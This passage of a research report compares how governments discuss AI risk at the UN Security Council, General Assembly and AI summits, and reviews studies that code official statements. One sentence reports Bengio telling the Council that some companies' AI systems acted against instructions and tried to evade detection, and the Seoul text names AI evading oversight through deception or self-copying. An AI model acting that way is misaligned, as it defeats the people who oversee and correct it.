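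The two speeches differ because an election brought in a new government with different views. Even so, a foreign official who took Harris's words as a guide to American policy would have been wrong by early 2025, and might reasonably discount the next American warning, whichever government gave it.

### Three meetings of the Security Council

Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. He told members that the biggest changes were still to come and that the gains to humanity would surely be immense, according to *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*. China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. China was warning about losing control of the technology, whereas the American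 warning was about governments like China's using it for censorship and repression. The meeting also highlighted the need for continued dialogue between nations, according to Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*.

Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, chaired the second meeting in December 2024. He began with AI's benefits, citing new medicines and better forecasts of natural disasters. He warned first of cyberattacks, then of surveillance of journalists and dissidents, and of weapons that malfunction and accidentally start a conflict. He did not warn that AI systems might escape human control, but South Korea said that threats could come from AI "being out of human control" as well as from people abusing it. Yann LeCun of the technology company Meta, one of the two experts who briefed the meeting, told members there was no evidence that current forms of AI posed an existential risk.

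According to the United Nations transcript, Blinken said that American companies had promised to create watermarks for AI-generated content and to improve their cybersecurity. He also said that the United States had proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI, launched a network of safety institutes, signed a treaty on human rights and AI, and persuaded nearly 60 governments to accept guidelines for military use. Apart from the treaty, these were voluntary commitments, and Blinken cited no American law or penalty. China's delegate cited a development plan from 2017, an ethics code from 2021 and a 2023 measure that he called the world's first legislation on generative AI, all adopted at home. According to the theory of costly signals, such rules should persuade listeners more than promises do, if China enforces them.

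Russia's delegate accused the United States of hypocrisy, arguing that it had written the rules of world trade and then broken them when they no longer suited it. He said the American resolution on AI had called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, yet on 11 December the United States had blacklisted four more Russian technology companies, including NtechLab, which makes facial recognition software. The United States had endorsed that principle, but the delegate's complaint was about trade, and he did not mention how the United States governed AI at home. Russia also had an interest in complaining, because the sanctions hurt its companies.

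Other governments' emphasis had shifted by then. Britain had hosted a summit on frontier risks, but Kariuki's *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security* concentrated on peacekeeping and on £58 million for AI research in six African countries. Malta, which had played down the danger in 2023, now asked for national laws on fairness and transparency, and spoke of bias against marginalised groups. France listed disinformation and cyberattacks, and announced that its own summit would also cover AI's environmental effects and market concentration.

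By September 2025 more governments were willing to talk about catastrophe. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, compared AI to a tiger cub that might grow into a predator or a companion. He said that if AI ever destroyed humanity, the cause would probably be a failure to agree on common rules. Slovenia's president called AI both an existential threat and a great opportunity. Russia's delegate warned that a race to develop AI could, like the arms race, pose "an existential risk to humanity's future". But he argued, as Russia had in 2024, that the Council was the wrong place to discuss it because Western states had too many seats there. Russia preferred UN bodies in which every country takes part.

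China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, began with the principle that AI should serve people, and called for human control over AI, restraint by the major military powers and a central role for the UN. He offered developing countries 200 training programmes. He did not mention surveillance or people wronged by automated decisions. France's delegate, unusually, cited a binding law at home, saying that France was implementing the European Union's regulation of high-risk AI. Both speeches are in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript that misspells many names but is clear enough to follow.

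### Counting the words in two speeches

Two speeches from the 2025 debate are close enough in length to compare. In the transcript, David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, used 463 words and Kratsios, for the United States, used 487, both counting greetings and thanks.

Each sentence goes into one row. A sentence counts as describing a harm or a benefit only if it names something specific that AI does or might do. A harm is a future catastrophe if it could bring mass death or a lasting loss of human control, and a present harm if the speaker says it is already happening. Any other harm goes into a separate row. A sentence that names several harms is sorted by the first one. All other sentences, including policy, praise and neutral remarks about AI's power, go into the last row.

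| Words about | Lammy (Britain) | Kratsios (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Future catastrophe | 17 | 0 |
| Present harm | 0 | 0 |
| Other harm | 53 | 45 |
| Benefits | 53 | 99 |
| Everything else | 340 | 343 |
| Total | 463 | 487 |

Lammy's 17 words are one sentence about new chemical and biological weapons and disinformation. He gave 35 words to Britain's AI Security Institute and its support for an international safety report. Kratsios gave about twice as many words to benefits as Lammy did. He mentioned the misuse of AI for political control, then warned that too much regulation would make tyranny more likely. Neither described anyone AI had already harmed.

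Small changes to the counting rule alter the result. Kratsios spent 30 words dismissing "so-called existential risk", along with social equity and climate change, as an ideological fixation. If the rule counted every sentence that mentions catastrophe, he would score 30 words to Lammy's 17 and appear the more worried of the two. In *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, Lammy also said that superintelligence was on the horizon and that very powerful AI was about to flood people's lives, but he did not make clear whether this was a promise or a threat. Counting those two sentences as catastrophe would raise his total to 49. Anyone who reports such figures should publish the rule with them, and preferably have a second person apply it.

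The pair is also too small to represent the debate. In the *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate* (2025), Australia's foreign minister began with AI's benefits for schools, health care and peacekeeping, but soon said that the world was already witnessing "a collapse of truth". That sentence alone would put words in the present-harm row. The UN's own summary, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, can also mislead, because it opens with speakers' warnings that misused AI could pose an existential threat, while most speakers spent far more time on disinformation, weapons and unequal access.

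### September 2026

A year later, according to Xinhua, Bengio told the Council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) described industry leaders as pleading for controls on the technology they were designing.

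President Trump had already answered them in the General Assembly the day before. He ridiculed predictions that AI could "kill us all", said that whoever won the AI race would win everything, and promised to keep the United States ahead of China. He also asked the world to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He applied the word to AI in general, whereas many researchers use it for a future system that far exceeds human ability, which is the focus of warnings about loss of control.

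In the Council, Kratsios rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. He said that the United States had acted to keep the frontier "moving safely and responsibly" and that there was no reason to pause, according to Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026). His position had changed a little since his 2025 speech, in which he called existential risk a distraction. He now also claimed that his government had acted on safety, which is a stronger position in debate but gives critics a claim to check.

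France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, argued that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks meant first ensuring human control, and that each state should decide its own controls. These summaries come from *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report.

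Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the company heads that the companies could not prevent disaster alone. He asked for rigorous tests of frontier models, openness from the companies and stronger defences against AI-enabled attacks. The text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office lists jobs and the protection of children among the subjects for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It does not mention discrimination or people wronged by a public body's use of AI.

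| Government | Leading danger | Harms missing from the speech or press reports | Remedy | Own record cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Losing the race to China; global control | Discrimination; wrongful decisions; loss of control except to dismiss it | National laws, wide adoption, no pause | Tests with companies; work on software vulnerabilities; guidance on existing law |
| China | Security risks in general | Surveillance; harm to particular people | International cooperation; equal weight for development and security | None reported |
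| France | Capabilities outrunning human understanding | Harm to particular people | Rules and oversight made through the UN | None reported |
| Britain | A disaster that companies cannot prevent alone | Discrimination; wrongful decisions | Tests, transparency, resilience, global standards | AI Security Institute |
| Russia | Loss of human control | Harm to particular people | National controls; talks between states by consensus | None reported |

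Press accounts cover the Chinese, French and Russian speeches in only a sentence or two each, so the blanks in those rows may reflect what reporters left out. The American and British rows are more reliable. Both governments cited work on frontier systems, and neither cited a case of compensating someone or fining a company.

*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's position even with Xi Jinping's. The contrast is fair on the danger itself, but the United States was not alone in its view of who should respond, since Russia also wanted each state to decide on its own controls. The two positions still differ, because Russia supports intergovernmental talks and a coordinating role for the UN. Russia would be grouped with France in a count of governments that "support AI safety", but with the United States in a count of those that want decisions made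 nationally. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) omitted this overlap between Russia and the United States, describing the meeting as American rejection set against a Chinese call for shared governance.

Britain's two speeches that week also differed. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, addressed the Assembly the day before Miliband. Burnham (2026), in *PM speech at UNGA*, began his discussion of these threats with Russian disinformation, on which he said the Kremlin spends about £1.3 billion a year, and cyberattacks. He said that AI would "multiply the threat" and promised a national centre to detect and disrupt such campaigns. Miliband spoke of disaster befalling the world. The difference reflected the speakers' circumstances rather than a change in government policy. Burnham was a new prime minister seeking a larger role for Britain as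 an "honest broker", as the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* reported, and he did not want to sound like a "doom-monger". Miliband was replying to company heads who had just described possible catastrophes.

None of these texts shows whether anyone present changed position. Russia repeated an objection to Western-led rules that it had made for years, and the United States rejected global governance in both 2025 and 2026. A speech may still influence officials who weren't there or strengthen a minister in an argument at home, but researchers would need diplomatic cables, interviews or later votes to find that out.

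### Should capacity come before common rules?

TRT Haber's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reported that Kratsios told the Council countries should make their own arrangements for understanding and using AI, in place of a global regulatory framework. He added that the world could realise AI's potential only through cooperation built on "sovereign infrastructure and domestic capacity". The underlying argument is that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand. Governments come to understand AI by developing and using it at home, so they should build their own capacity before anyone writes rules for the whole world. Kratsios also appealed to democratic accountability, saying that legislators in the United States and elsewhere answer to their own people.

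There are good reasons for governments to be able to test AI models themselves. A regulator that cannot test a model has to rely on what the company tells it, and may ban something harmless while missing the real danger. If most members of a global body were in that position, the few governments with expertise would in practice write the rules, and the others would vote on documents they could not assess. Britain's influence on AI risk owes much to an institute whose staff can examine frontier models themselves.

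But Barrot drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap in understanding. He argued that if AI's capabilities are growing faster than people can understand them, development should keep pace with understanding. Kratsios would let development continue and delay common rules. Which of them is right depends on whether a delay in useful technology would be worse than an accident with a system that nobody could control, and Kratsios did not compare the two.

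The argument that building capacity calls for purely national rules is weaker. Few countries have the resources to test frontier models alone, and Kratsios conceded in New Delhi in February 2026 that complete self-sufficiency in AI was unrealistic for any country, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Countries that need each other to build AI probably also need each other to understand it, so shared laboratories or a common incident-reporting system might build national capacity faster. Amodei's proposals to the Council included joint evaluation systems that would let states assess frontier models.

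A country that builds its own capacity is also still exposed to failures abroad. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* criticized Kratsios's 2025 speech on the grounds that sovereignty would not protect Americans from a pandemic caused by a weapon that someone abroad designed with AI's help. Even if the United States governed its own companies perfectly, it would still depend on how well other governments controlled theirs. Kratsios could answer that a global regulator might fail too, and that 190 capable states would be safer than 190 weak ones under a treaty. That is a fair objection to a badly designed treaty, but it does not show that countries should refuse to agree on limits while they build their capacity.

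The word "capacity" is also ambiguous in this argument, since it can mean either computers, data centres and models or inspectors, laws and courts. In New Delhi, Kratsios defined real AI sovereignty as owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's people, and the United States runs a programme to export that technology. A country that buys an American system gains the ability to use AI, but may learn little about how to test it or punish its misuse. The United States' interest in selling gives listeners a reason to discount its advice, though it doesn't make the advice wrong. Kratsios's premise is also awkward for his own country, which by his account understands the technology best and should therefore be readiest to regulate it.

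Ahmed Attaf, Algeria's foreign minister, had raised the shortage of capacity a year earlier and drawn a different lesson. He told the Council in September 2025 that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted "the necessary information technology regulations", and called this a sign of weak legal frameworks in most African states. That count covers rules for information technology in general, so the number with a law written for AI could well have been lower. Attaf also said that internet coverage in Africa was 38%, compared with a world average above 68%, and that the continent had 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data.

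Governments seldom volunteer such figures in the Security Council, and the admission makes Attaf's account more believable than a list of achievements would have been. But he risked little by making it, because he was describing a continent and so embarrassed no single government. A speaker who wants investment and training also has good reason to describe what is missing. He said Algeria itself was carrying out a national strategy for digital transformation. The previous December, Algeria's delegate had listed a national AI research strategy and a scientific council for AI, and had not mentioned any gap in Algerian law.

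Attaf asked for investment, training and new laws to fill these gaps. Because AI was already arriving from elsewhere, he asked at the same time for clear international rules on military AI, including a requirement that a human always make the decision to use lethal force. He said Africa refused to become a "lab rat" on which others test the technology, especially in war. In the same debate, Somalia's president warned of digital colonialism, with outsiders controlling the data and systems on which African countries depend.

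How much capacity a country needs depends on the rule. Most African states lack the specialists to test frontier models, so Kratsios's advice to learn first is sensible for them when a rule depends on such testing. But a government doesn't need a data centre to understand and sign a ban on weapons that kill without a human decision, though it may need outside help to find out who is breaking it.

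## Studies that code large sets of official statements

Finding patterns in official statements across many governments and years takes hundreds of texts. Researchers code these texts by sorting passages into categories under written rules and counting the results. Nobody appears to have coded how governments in general speak abroad about catastrophic AI risk. The closest studies cover China's speeches at the UN, statements by African governments, and American and Chinese policy documents.

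### How coding works

Researchers first choose a corpus, the body of texts they will study, such as every speech a government gave at the UN over two years. They write a codebook that defines each category and gives rules for doubtful cases. Coders then assign passages to the categories. At least two coders should work separately on some of the same passages, because a count is unreliable if a second reader would have produced a different one.

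The percentage of passages on which coders agree can mislead when a category is rare, as catastrophe is. Suppose that two coders read 100 passages and each marks five as catastrophic, but only two of the five are the same. They disagree about six passages, so they agree on 94%, which sounds excellent. But they would have agreed on most passages by luck, since nearly all of them are about something else. The usual remedy is a measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

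alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. In this example the observed disagreement is 6% and chance would produce about 9.5%, so alpha is only 0.37.

Real coders run into the same problem. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated coding tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts for each. The three, all doctoral students, coded every text separately. In a task from a study of climate change in UN debates, coders judged whether a text presented climate as a security matter. The three agreed on 87% of judgements, but alpha was only 0.43. Alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and slightly below zero for emotive language. They had no training for the tasks and worked from codebooks they had reconstructed from published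 articles, so a trained team would probably do better. When they rewrote one vague codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Coding for "catastrophic AI risk", like coding for "climate security", requires judging how a speaker presents a threat, not just looking for a word.

The same authors had 13 large language models apply the codebooks. All but the oldest agreed with the human coders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, and the models tended to disagree with each other on the same texts that the humans did. Language models can therefore code thousands of speeches cheaply, but they will not resolve disagreements caused by vague definitions.

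*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) is a carefully checked study of 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Search terms in many languages picked out 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, and a language model classified 5,317 of these as about AI and work. The researchers did not tell the model the speaker's party or what they expected to find. The model recorded separately what each speaker thought AI would do to work and what the speaker wanted done about it.

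A human coder then checked 538 speeches. The coder and the model scored 0.95 on Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance, when judging whether a speech concerned AI and work. The score fell to 0.68 when a second coder checked 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty. Promoting adoption and investment made up 55% of the responses speakers proposed, and regulation or restriction made up 22%. Governing parties stressed opportunity more than opposition parties did, even after controlling for ideology, country and year. Since only governments speak for their countries at the UN, foreign audiences may hear a more optimistic account of AI than a country's own parliament does.

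### A record of every General Debate

The UN General Debate Corpus is the obvious collection of speeches for comparing governments. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov, 2017) introduced it with 7,314 speeches from 1970 to 2014. *Words to unite nations* (Jankin, Baturo and Dasandi, 2025) extended it to cover every year since 1946, with more than 10,000 speeches from 202 countries, some of which no longer exist. Anyone can search it by country, topic, word or year on the project's website, *UN Speeches*.

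The corpus suits this purpose because nearly every government speaks on the same occasion each year and chooses its own subjects. Votes in the Assembly cover only a few issues, and governments cast them under pressure from donors and allies. A spokesperson for Germany's mission told Baturo and colleagues that the speeches were "the most sovereign thing that a country does as a member of the UN". The speeches aren't necessarily sincere, however. President Obama spoke harshly about Iran in 2012 and far more gently in 2013, when the two countries were holding secret talks. A change in how a government speaks about AI could likewise reflect secret negotiations.

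No published study appears to have used any edition of the corpus to measure talk of AI risk. *Automated Speech Generation from UN General Assembly Statements*, a 2019 paper, used UN speeches to generate artificial ones instead. UN staff used AI to analyse the 2023 speeches, but UN Geneva's *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* (2023) reports only broad themes, led by climate, development and peace. Other figures only count mentions. The Digital Watch Observatory (2023), which follows digital policy, found that 39 speeches mentioned AI that year. The Center on International Cooperation's count for 2026 was more than three times as high, although the two organisations may have counted differently.

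Counting mentions cannot distinguish a warning from a joke about the warning, and the standard software cannot either. Baturo and colleagues demonstrated a method called Wordscores, in which the researcher picks two opposed texts, such as the American and Russian speeches, and a program places every other speech between them according to how often it uses the same words. The program ignores grammar and word order, so it would treat President Trump's mockery in 2026 of predictions that AI could "kill us all" much like the predictions themselves. AI also takes up little of most speeches. All digital subjects together made up 2.5% of the text of the 2023 debate, so a program that compared whole speeches would mostly measure what governments said about wars, poverty and the climate.

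### China's speeches at the UN

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), in *Framing AI at the UN*, studied a single government in much more depth. They gathered 794 Chinese-language texts from the website of China's UN mission, covering speeches that Chinese diplomats gave on all subjects in 2024 and 2025. They coded passages under seven headings: development, society, security, governance, economy, AI, and the West and its dominance. AI accounted for 322 of the 8,451 coded passages, or 3.8%.

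They then counted which other headings applied to the same passages as AI. Of the 412 pairings, 165 were with development (40.0%), 121 with governance (29.4%) and 54 with security (13.1%). These shares are hard to interpret alone, because Chinese diplomats talk about development whatever the subject. For comparison, the right-hand column below, calculated from the authors' counts, gives each theme's share of all the passages coded under headings other than AI.

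| Theme | Share of pairings with AI | Share of all other coded passages |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Governance | 29.4% | 7.9% |
| Security | 13.1% | 23.7% |
| Society | 8.7% | 23.9% |
| Economy | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| The West and its dominance | 1.7% | 2.9% |

Development is only slightly more prominent than usual when the subject is AI, while governance is almost four times as prominent and security about half as prominent. Chinese diplomats seem to have presented AI as something to share and to make rules for, and less as a threat than their other speeches would suggest. The comparison is rough because one passage can come under several headings. The count for the smallest category is also 196 in the paper's text but 232 in its table, a difference too small to affect the main result.

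The 13.1% covers everything under the security heading, which includes cyberattacks, data protection and weapons as well as threats to humanity, so it does not measure how often China warns of catastrophe. China's delegate told the Security Council in December 2024 that military AI concerned "the future and destiny of all mankind", and a coder would have put that sentence under the same heading as a remark about stolen data. The coder might have put a warning about losing control of AI under governance instead, if the speaker was asking for rules.

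The diplomats also used China's record at home as an argument. China's delegate listed domestic plans and rules in the Security Council in 2024, and the diplomats described a training workshop in Shanghai that drew nearly 40 countries. "We are both advocates and implementers," one said in a speech. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło interpreted these references as an effort to present China as a responsible power. They did not study whether foreign listeners were convinced.

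The authors found no discussion in the speeches of how China uses AI for surveillance or controls algorithms at home, and little on how anyone would enforce the principles it promotes. They call these omissions "strategic silences" and consider the vagueness deliberate. The omissions are worth knowing about because two years of speeches could have contained a counterexample. But none of the study's seven headings covers surveillance or enforcement, so the finding comes from the authors' reading and not from a count.

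Deliberate silence is harder to prove. Diplomats rarely bring up facts that embarrass their own governments, and the American and British speakers in the Council in September 2026 did not either. The study has no comparison country, so it cannot show whether China is more silent than other countries. Even if it is, only instructions to diplomats, early drafts or interviews could show that officials planned the omission.

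### African governments and the luxury-good explanation

For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued by ten African states and the African Union between 2023 and 2026. They also read national AI strategies or policy frameworks from the African Union and thirteen countries, though their introduction says twelve. They judged the collection too small and varied to analyse with software, so they read each document in full and graded its tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety.

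They divide safety into two kinds. "Proximate" safety concerns near-term problems such as disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime, and roughly corresponds to present harms. "Structural" safety, only part of which concerns catastrophic risk, covers the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democratic control, and advanced systems that pursue goals that conflict with human welfare.

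Every strategy scored high on development. Attention to safety varied widely and focused mostly on present harms. Morocco was the most cautious. It was the only country to score high on safety in both its strategy and its public statements, and the only one whose statements scored below "high" on development. Ethiopia's public statements were among the least focused on safety, and the paper quotes its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

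Ethiopia's strategy, however, scored medium-high on safety. The authors graded both the strategies and the public statements of nine states. Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda gave safety more attention in their strategies, and only South Africa gave it more in its statements. The authors warn that governments may not be able to carry out everything they promise in their strategies.

A country's income may explain some of the variation in these grades, but it cannot explain much of it. The paper considers whether AI safety is a luxury good, which governments attend to only once people have enough food, schools and electricity. If so, richer governments should talk about safety more. Morocco and South Africa, which are fairly well off by African standards, fit this prediction. But Egypt's strategy scored low on safety, while those of Rwanda and Ethiopia, which are much poorer, scored medium-high.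 The United States, the richest country of all, also fits badly, because its officials have lately told foreign audiences far more about AI's benefits than its dangers.

The luxury-good explanation also assumes that attention to development comes at the expense of safety. All of the strategies scored high on development, so comparing them cannot test this assumption. But Nigeria's and Morocco's also scored high on safety, which shows that a strategy can give attention to both.

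Iluobe and Selvan raise two objections. One is that the AI risks most important to Africa have already arrived. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, doctored audio clips and automated accounts helped to stir up ethnic tension. This answers the claim that African governments can wait, but it does not refute the idea that safety is a luxury good, because poor countries also spend less on dangers that are already present, such as unsafe roads. The pattern in the documents gives that idea some support, since a government with little time for safety would sensibly begin with harms that already have victims.

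They also argue that the choice between safety and opportunity is partly artificial, because technology companies help decide which problems governments treat as urgent. This is plausible and could explain why countries with similar incomes speak differently, but the researchers did not measure company influence. A study could do so by comparing a government's statements before and after it signed a large deal with an AI company.

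A simpler explanation is that most African governments have no frontier AI companies to regulate. They can pass a law against election deepfakes but can do little alone about a model trained in California. That would explain why they discuss present harms to varying degrees and hardly mention loss of control. The study similarly argues that one country cannot manage structural risks alone and that these risks are harder to turn into policy.

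Their conclusion that structural risks are "largely absent" is better supported for loss of control than for concerns about who owns the technology. They mention Kenya's worries about data colonialism and the power of platforms when discussing proximate risks, even though they classify concentrated power and technological dependency as structural.

### American and Chinese documents side by side

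Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects the two countries might usefully discuss. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They extracted 430 passages, sorted them by type of risk and approach to governance, and graded the overlap between the two countries on each topic. Overlap was "strong" if most of the material showed the two countries understanding a topic the same way, "moderate" if there were also important differences, and "weak" if the evidence mostly pointed to different understandings or emphases.

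| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Users lacking information about a system; unreliable systems |
| Moderate | Systems failing in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Privacy |

"Dangerous capabilities" is the category closest to catastrophic risk, but its single grade covers a good deal of variation. The study found fairly strong overlap on AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, although American documents mentioned it more often. A Chinese standards committee included this danger in a 2024 safety standard but removed it from a later draft. A state-linked Chinese institute tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", the same heading as gambling and pornography. In the American documents, the question was instead how much a model adds to what an attacker could already learn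 online. The study found some Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or escapes human control, and much more American discussion of it.

The American documents represent their government better than the Chinese documents represent theirs. Companies wrote 13 of the Chinese documents, and those 13 supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages. On the American side, 161 of the 189 passages came from the executive branch, especially from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Some of the apparent overlap is therefore between the Biden White House and firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. These firms do not speak for the Chinese government, but the study includes them because they help shape national policy.

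President Trump rescinded Biden's order before the study was published, as the authors acknowledge. The American evidence on the two risks with strong overlap comes from a technical framework that predates the order, but the evidence on dangerous capabilities comes largely from the order itself and from AI companies' own reports. The study's evidence about official American policy is therefore most out of date on the risks closest to catastrophe. The authors expected continuity in areas such as technical standards and export controls. Washington's later rejection of global AI governance is compatible with the talks between the two countries that the authors recommended, but their grades are not a reliable description of current American policy.

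### What the designs allow

| Study | Texts | Audience | Category that would hold a catastrophic warning | Check on coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło | 794 Chinese speeches | Foreign | Security, along with cyberattacks and data protection | None reported |
| Iluobe and Selvan | 35 African statements, 14 strategies | Mixed | Structural safety, along with concentrated power | None reported |
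| Siddiqui and colleagues | 44 American and Chinese documents | Domestic | Dangerous capabilities, along with hacking and persuasion | Team review, no agreement score |
| Chueri and Törnberg | 5,317 speeches in 33 parliaments | Domestic | None; the study covers only AI's effects on work | Human checks with published scores |

These studies cannot be combined to show whether a government speaks differently at home and abroad. Two of them cover China, one analyzing what it tells foreigners and the other what it tells its own officials and companies, but the researchers used different categories. Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its domestic audience. Applying one codebook to both kinds of text would make the comparison possible and take fairly little work.

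The choice of occasions matters as much as the categories. The Chinese study includes speeches on every subject, so it can show how small a part AI plays in what China says at the UN. Iluobe and Selvan included only occasions on which AI was the main subject, so their study cannot show how AI ranks against other concerns. Some of these occasions also discourage talk of catastrophe, since a minister opening an AI centre is unlikely to say much about it. Their 35 statements came from eleven sources, or about three per source, so one optimistic speech at a launch could change a country's grade. Morocco's reputation for caution in its public statements may rest on very few texts.

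### A coding sheet for sequencing

A better study would start with whole speeches from the same forum. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a collection on LessWrong, gathers the relevant passages from 2023. These would be useful for practice, but they do not show how long a speaker took to reach the subject or what came before it. The Security Council's 2025 debate would make a good pilot because every speaker addressed AI on the same occasion and the United Nations has published a transcript. Researchers could then turn to the General Debates from 2022 onwards.

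Coders would fill in one row for each claim about harm. A sentence that mentions both deepfakes and human extinction would get two rows.

| Field | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Occasion | Forum, date, speaker and who chose the theme |
| Position | Where in the speech the claim begins, and the speech's length in words |
| Length | Number of words spent on the claim |
| Scale | A few people; many people; mass death or lasting loss of control; unclear |
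| Timing | Already happening; expected; unclear |
| Stance | Asserts the danger, reports someone else's view, or dismisses it |
| Remedy | None; research or talks; voluntary measures; binding rules |
| Pledge | Any promise that names who will act, and where it comes in the speech |
| Own record | None; plan; law; enforcement; admitted failure; compensation |
| Doubt | Whether another reading is reasonable |

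Scale and timing need their own fields because a topic such as cyberattacks doesn't indicate either. The stance field would keep Kratsios's 2025 dismissal of existential risk from being counted as a warning. At least two trained coders should work separately, without seeing the speaker's name or country where possible, and publish an alpha, a measure of their agreement, for every field. Without separate alphas, high agreement on a simple field, such as whether the speaker cited a law, could hide poor agreement on scale.

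The doubt field lets researchers report a range, as Nakamura and colleagues recommend. If 30 of 200 speeches clearly warn of catastrophe and another 14 might, the share is 15% when all the doubtful speeches count as "no" and 22% when they all count as "yes". A government's rise from 16% to 20% between two years would mean little if the doubtful cases alone could account for it.

To judge whether a government's silence on a subject is notable, researchers should list the subjects they expect, such as surveillance or wrongful benefit decisions, before reading the speeches. They should then count how many speakers at the same meeting mention each one. If China does not mention surveillance, the omission is notable when 40 of 60 governments do mention it, but ordinary when only three do.

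The position fields would show which danger a speaker raised first and which one the first promise addressed. Comparing the same government in the same forum over several years would show whether its emphasis had changed. This comparison should use word counts as well as shares. If a government devotes 200 words to present harms one year, and the same 200 plus 100 on catastrophe the next, the share for present harms falls from 100% to 67%. A study that relied on shares would wrongly count this as support for the displacement claim.

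An analysis of speeches cannot show the order in which a government acts, so a separate team that has not seen the coded speeches would need to date each law, budget and penalty and record whether it dealt with present harms or frontier systems. Researchers could then check whether work on present harms slowed after a government began to warn of catastrophe, and whether it also slowed in similar countries that gave no such warnings.

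## Evidence from joint declarations and votes

A government chooses the wording of its own speeches but has to bargain with others over the wording of a joint declaration, so a declaration shows what governments would accept together but not which of them wanted more. Governments also face pressure to go along, because one that refuses to sign may annoy the host and has to explain itself to journalists, and one that votes no at the UN appears by name in a public record.

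Refusals to sign a mild declaration are usually rarer than signatures, and they can be much stronger evidence of whether a government would accept binding limits on frontier AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the governments willing to accept such limits would sign, and that 90% of the unwilling ones would too. By Bayes' rule, a signature multiplies the odds that a government is willing by 95/90, or about 1.06, while a refusal multiplies them by 5/10, or 0.5. But some willing governments may refuse because they find the text too weak. If 10% of willing governments refused, the same share as unwilling ones, neither a signature nor a refusal would be evidence either way, so the stated reason for a refusal matters as much as the refusal itself.

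### Four summit declarations

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the summit text best known for its warning about frontier AI, raises present harms before frontier risks. Roughly the first 210 words cover AI's opportunities and everyday uses, and the next 105 cover risks in areas such as housing, employment and justice. The word "catastrophic" appears once, about 440 words in. The governments affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing issues such as bias, fairness and privacy, and called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks from frontier models and of possible responses.

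The strongest verb in the declaration is "resolve", and governments used it only for cooperation, research and dialogue. They resolved to identify and understand frontier risks and to act "as appropriate", a promise that would be hard to prove broken. The participants were 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States, China, India and Israel but not Russia.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced three texts, all of which appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration and an annex on safety science. They treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals and did not mention catastrophe. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement that put safety first. They wrote "severe" where the Bletchley governments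 had written "catastrophic", so a search for the earlier word would miss their warnings. But they described the dangers in more detail, naming AI that helps non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight through deception or copies itself without permission.

The Seoul ministers committed themselves more readily on innovation and inclusivity than on safety. The phrase "We are committed" occurs four times in their statement, always on the first two subjects, for example on AI education and on small companies' access to AI resources. On safety, they "recognize" their role and "plan" to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, aiming to have proposals ready before the next summit in Paris. They addressed present harms only through principles such as privacy and accountability. They listed welfare among the public services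 that AI would improve, but did not mention people already wronged by faulty welfare software.

Brazil, China and Ireland are on the Bletchley list but not on the Seoul ministers' list, which adds Mexico and New Zealand. China's absence matters most because it is the only one of the three with companies near the frontier of AI development. The texts contain no explanation for its absence.

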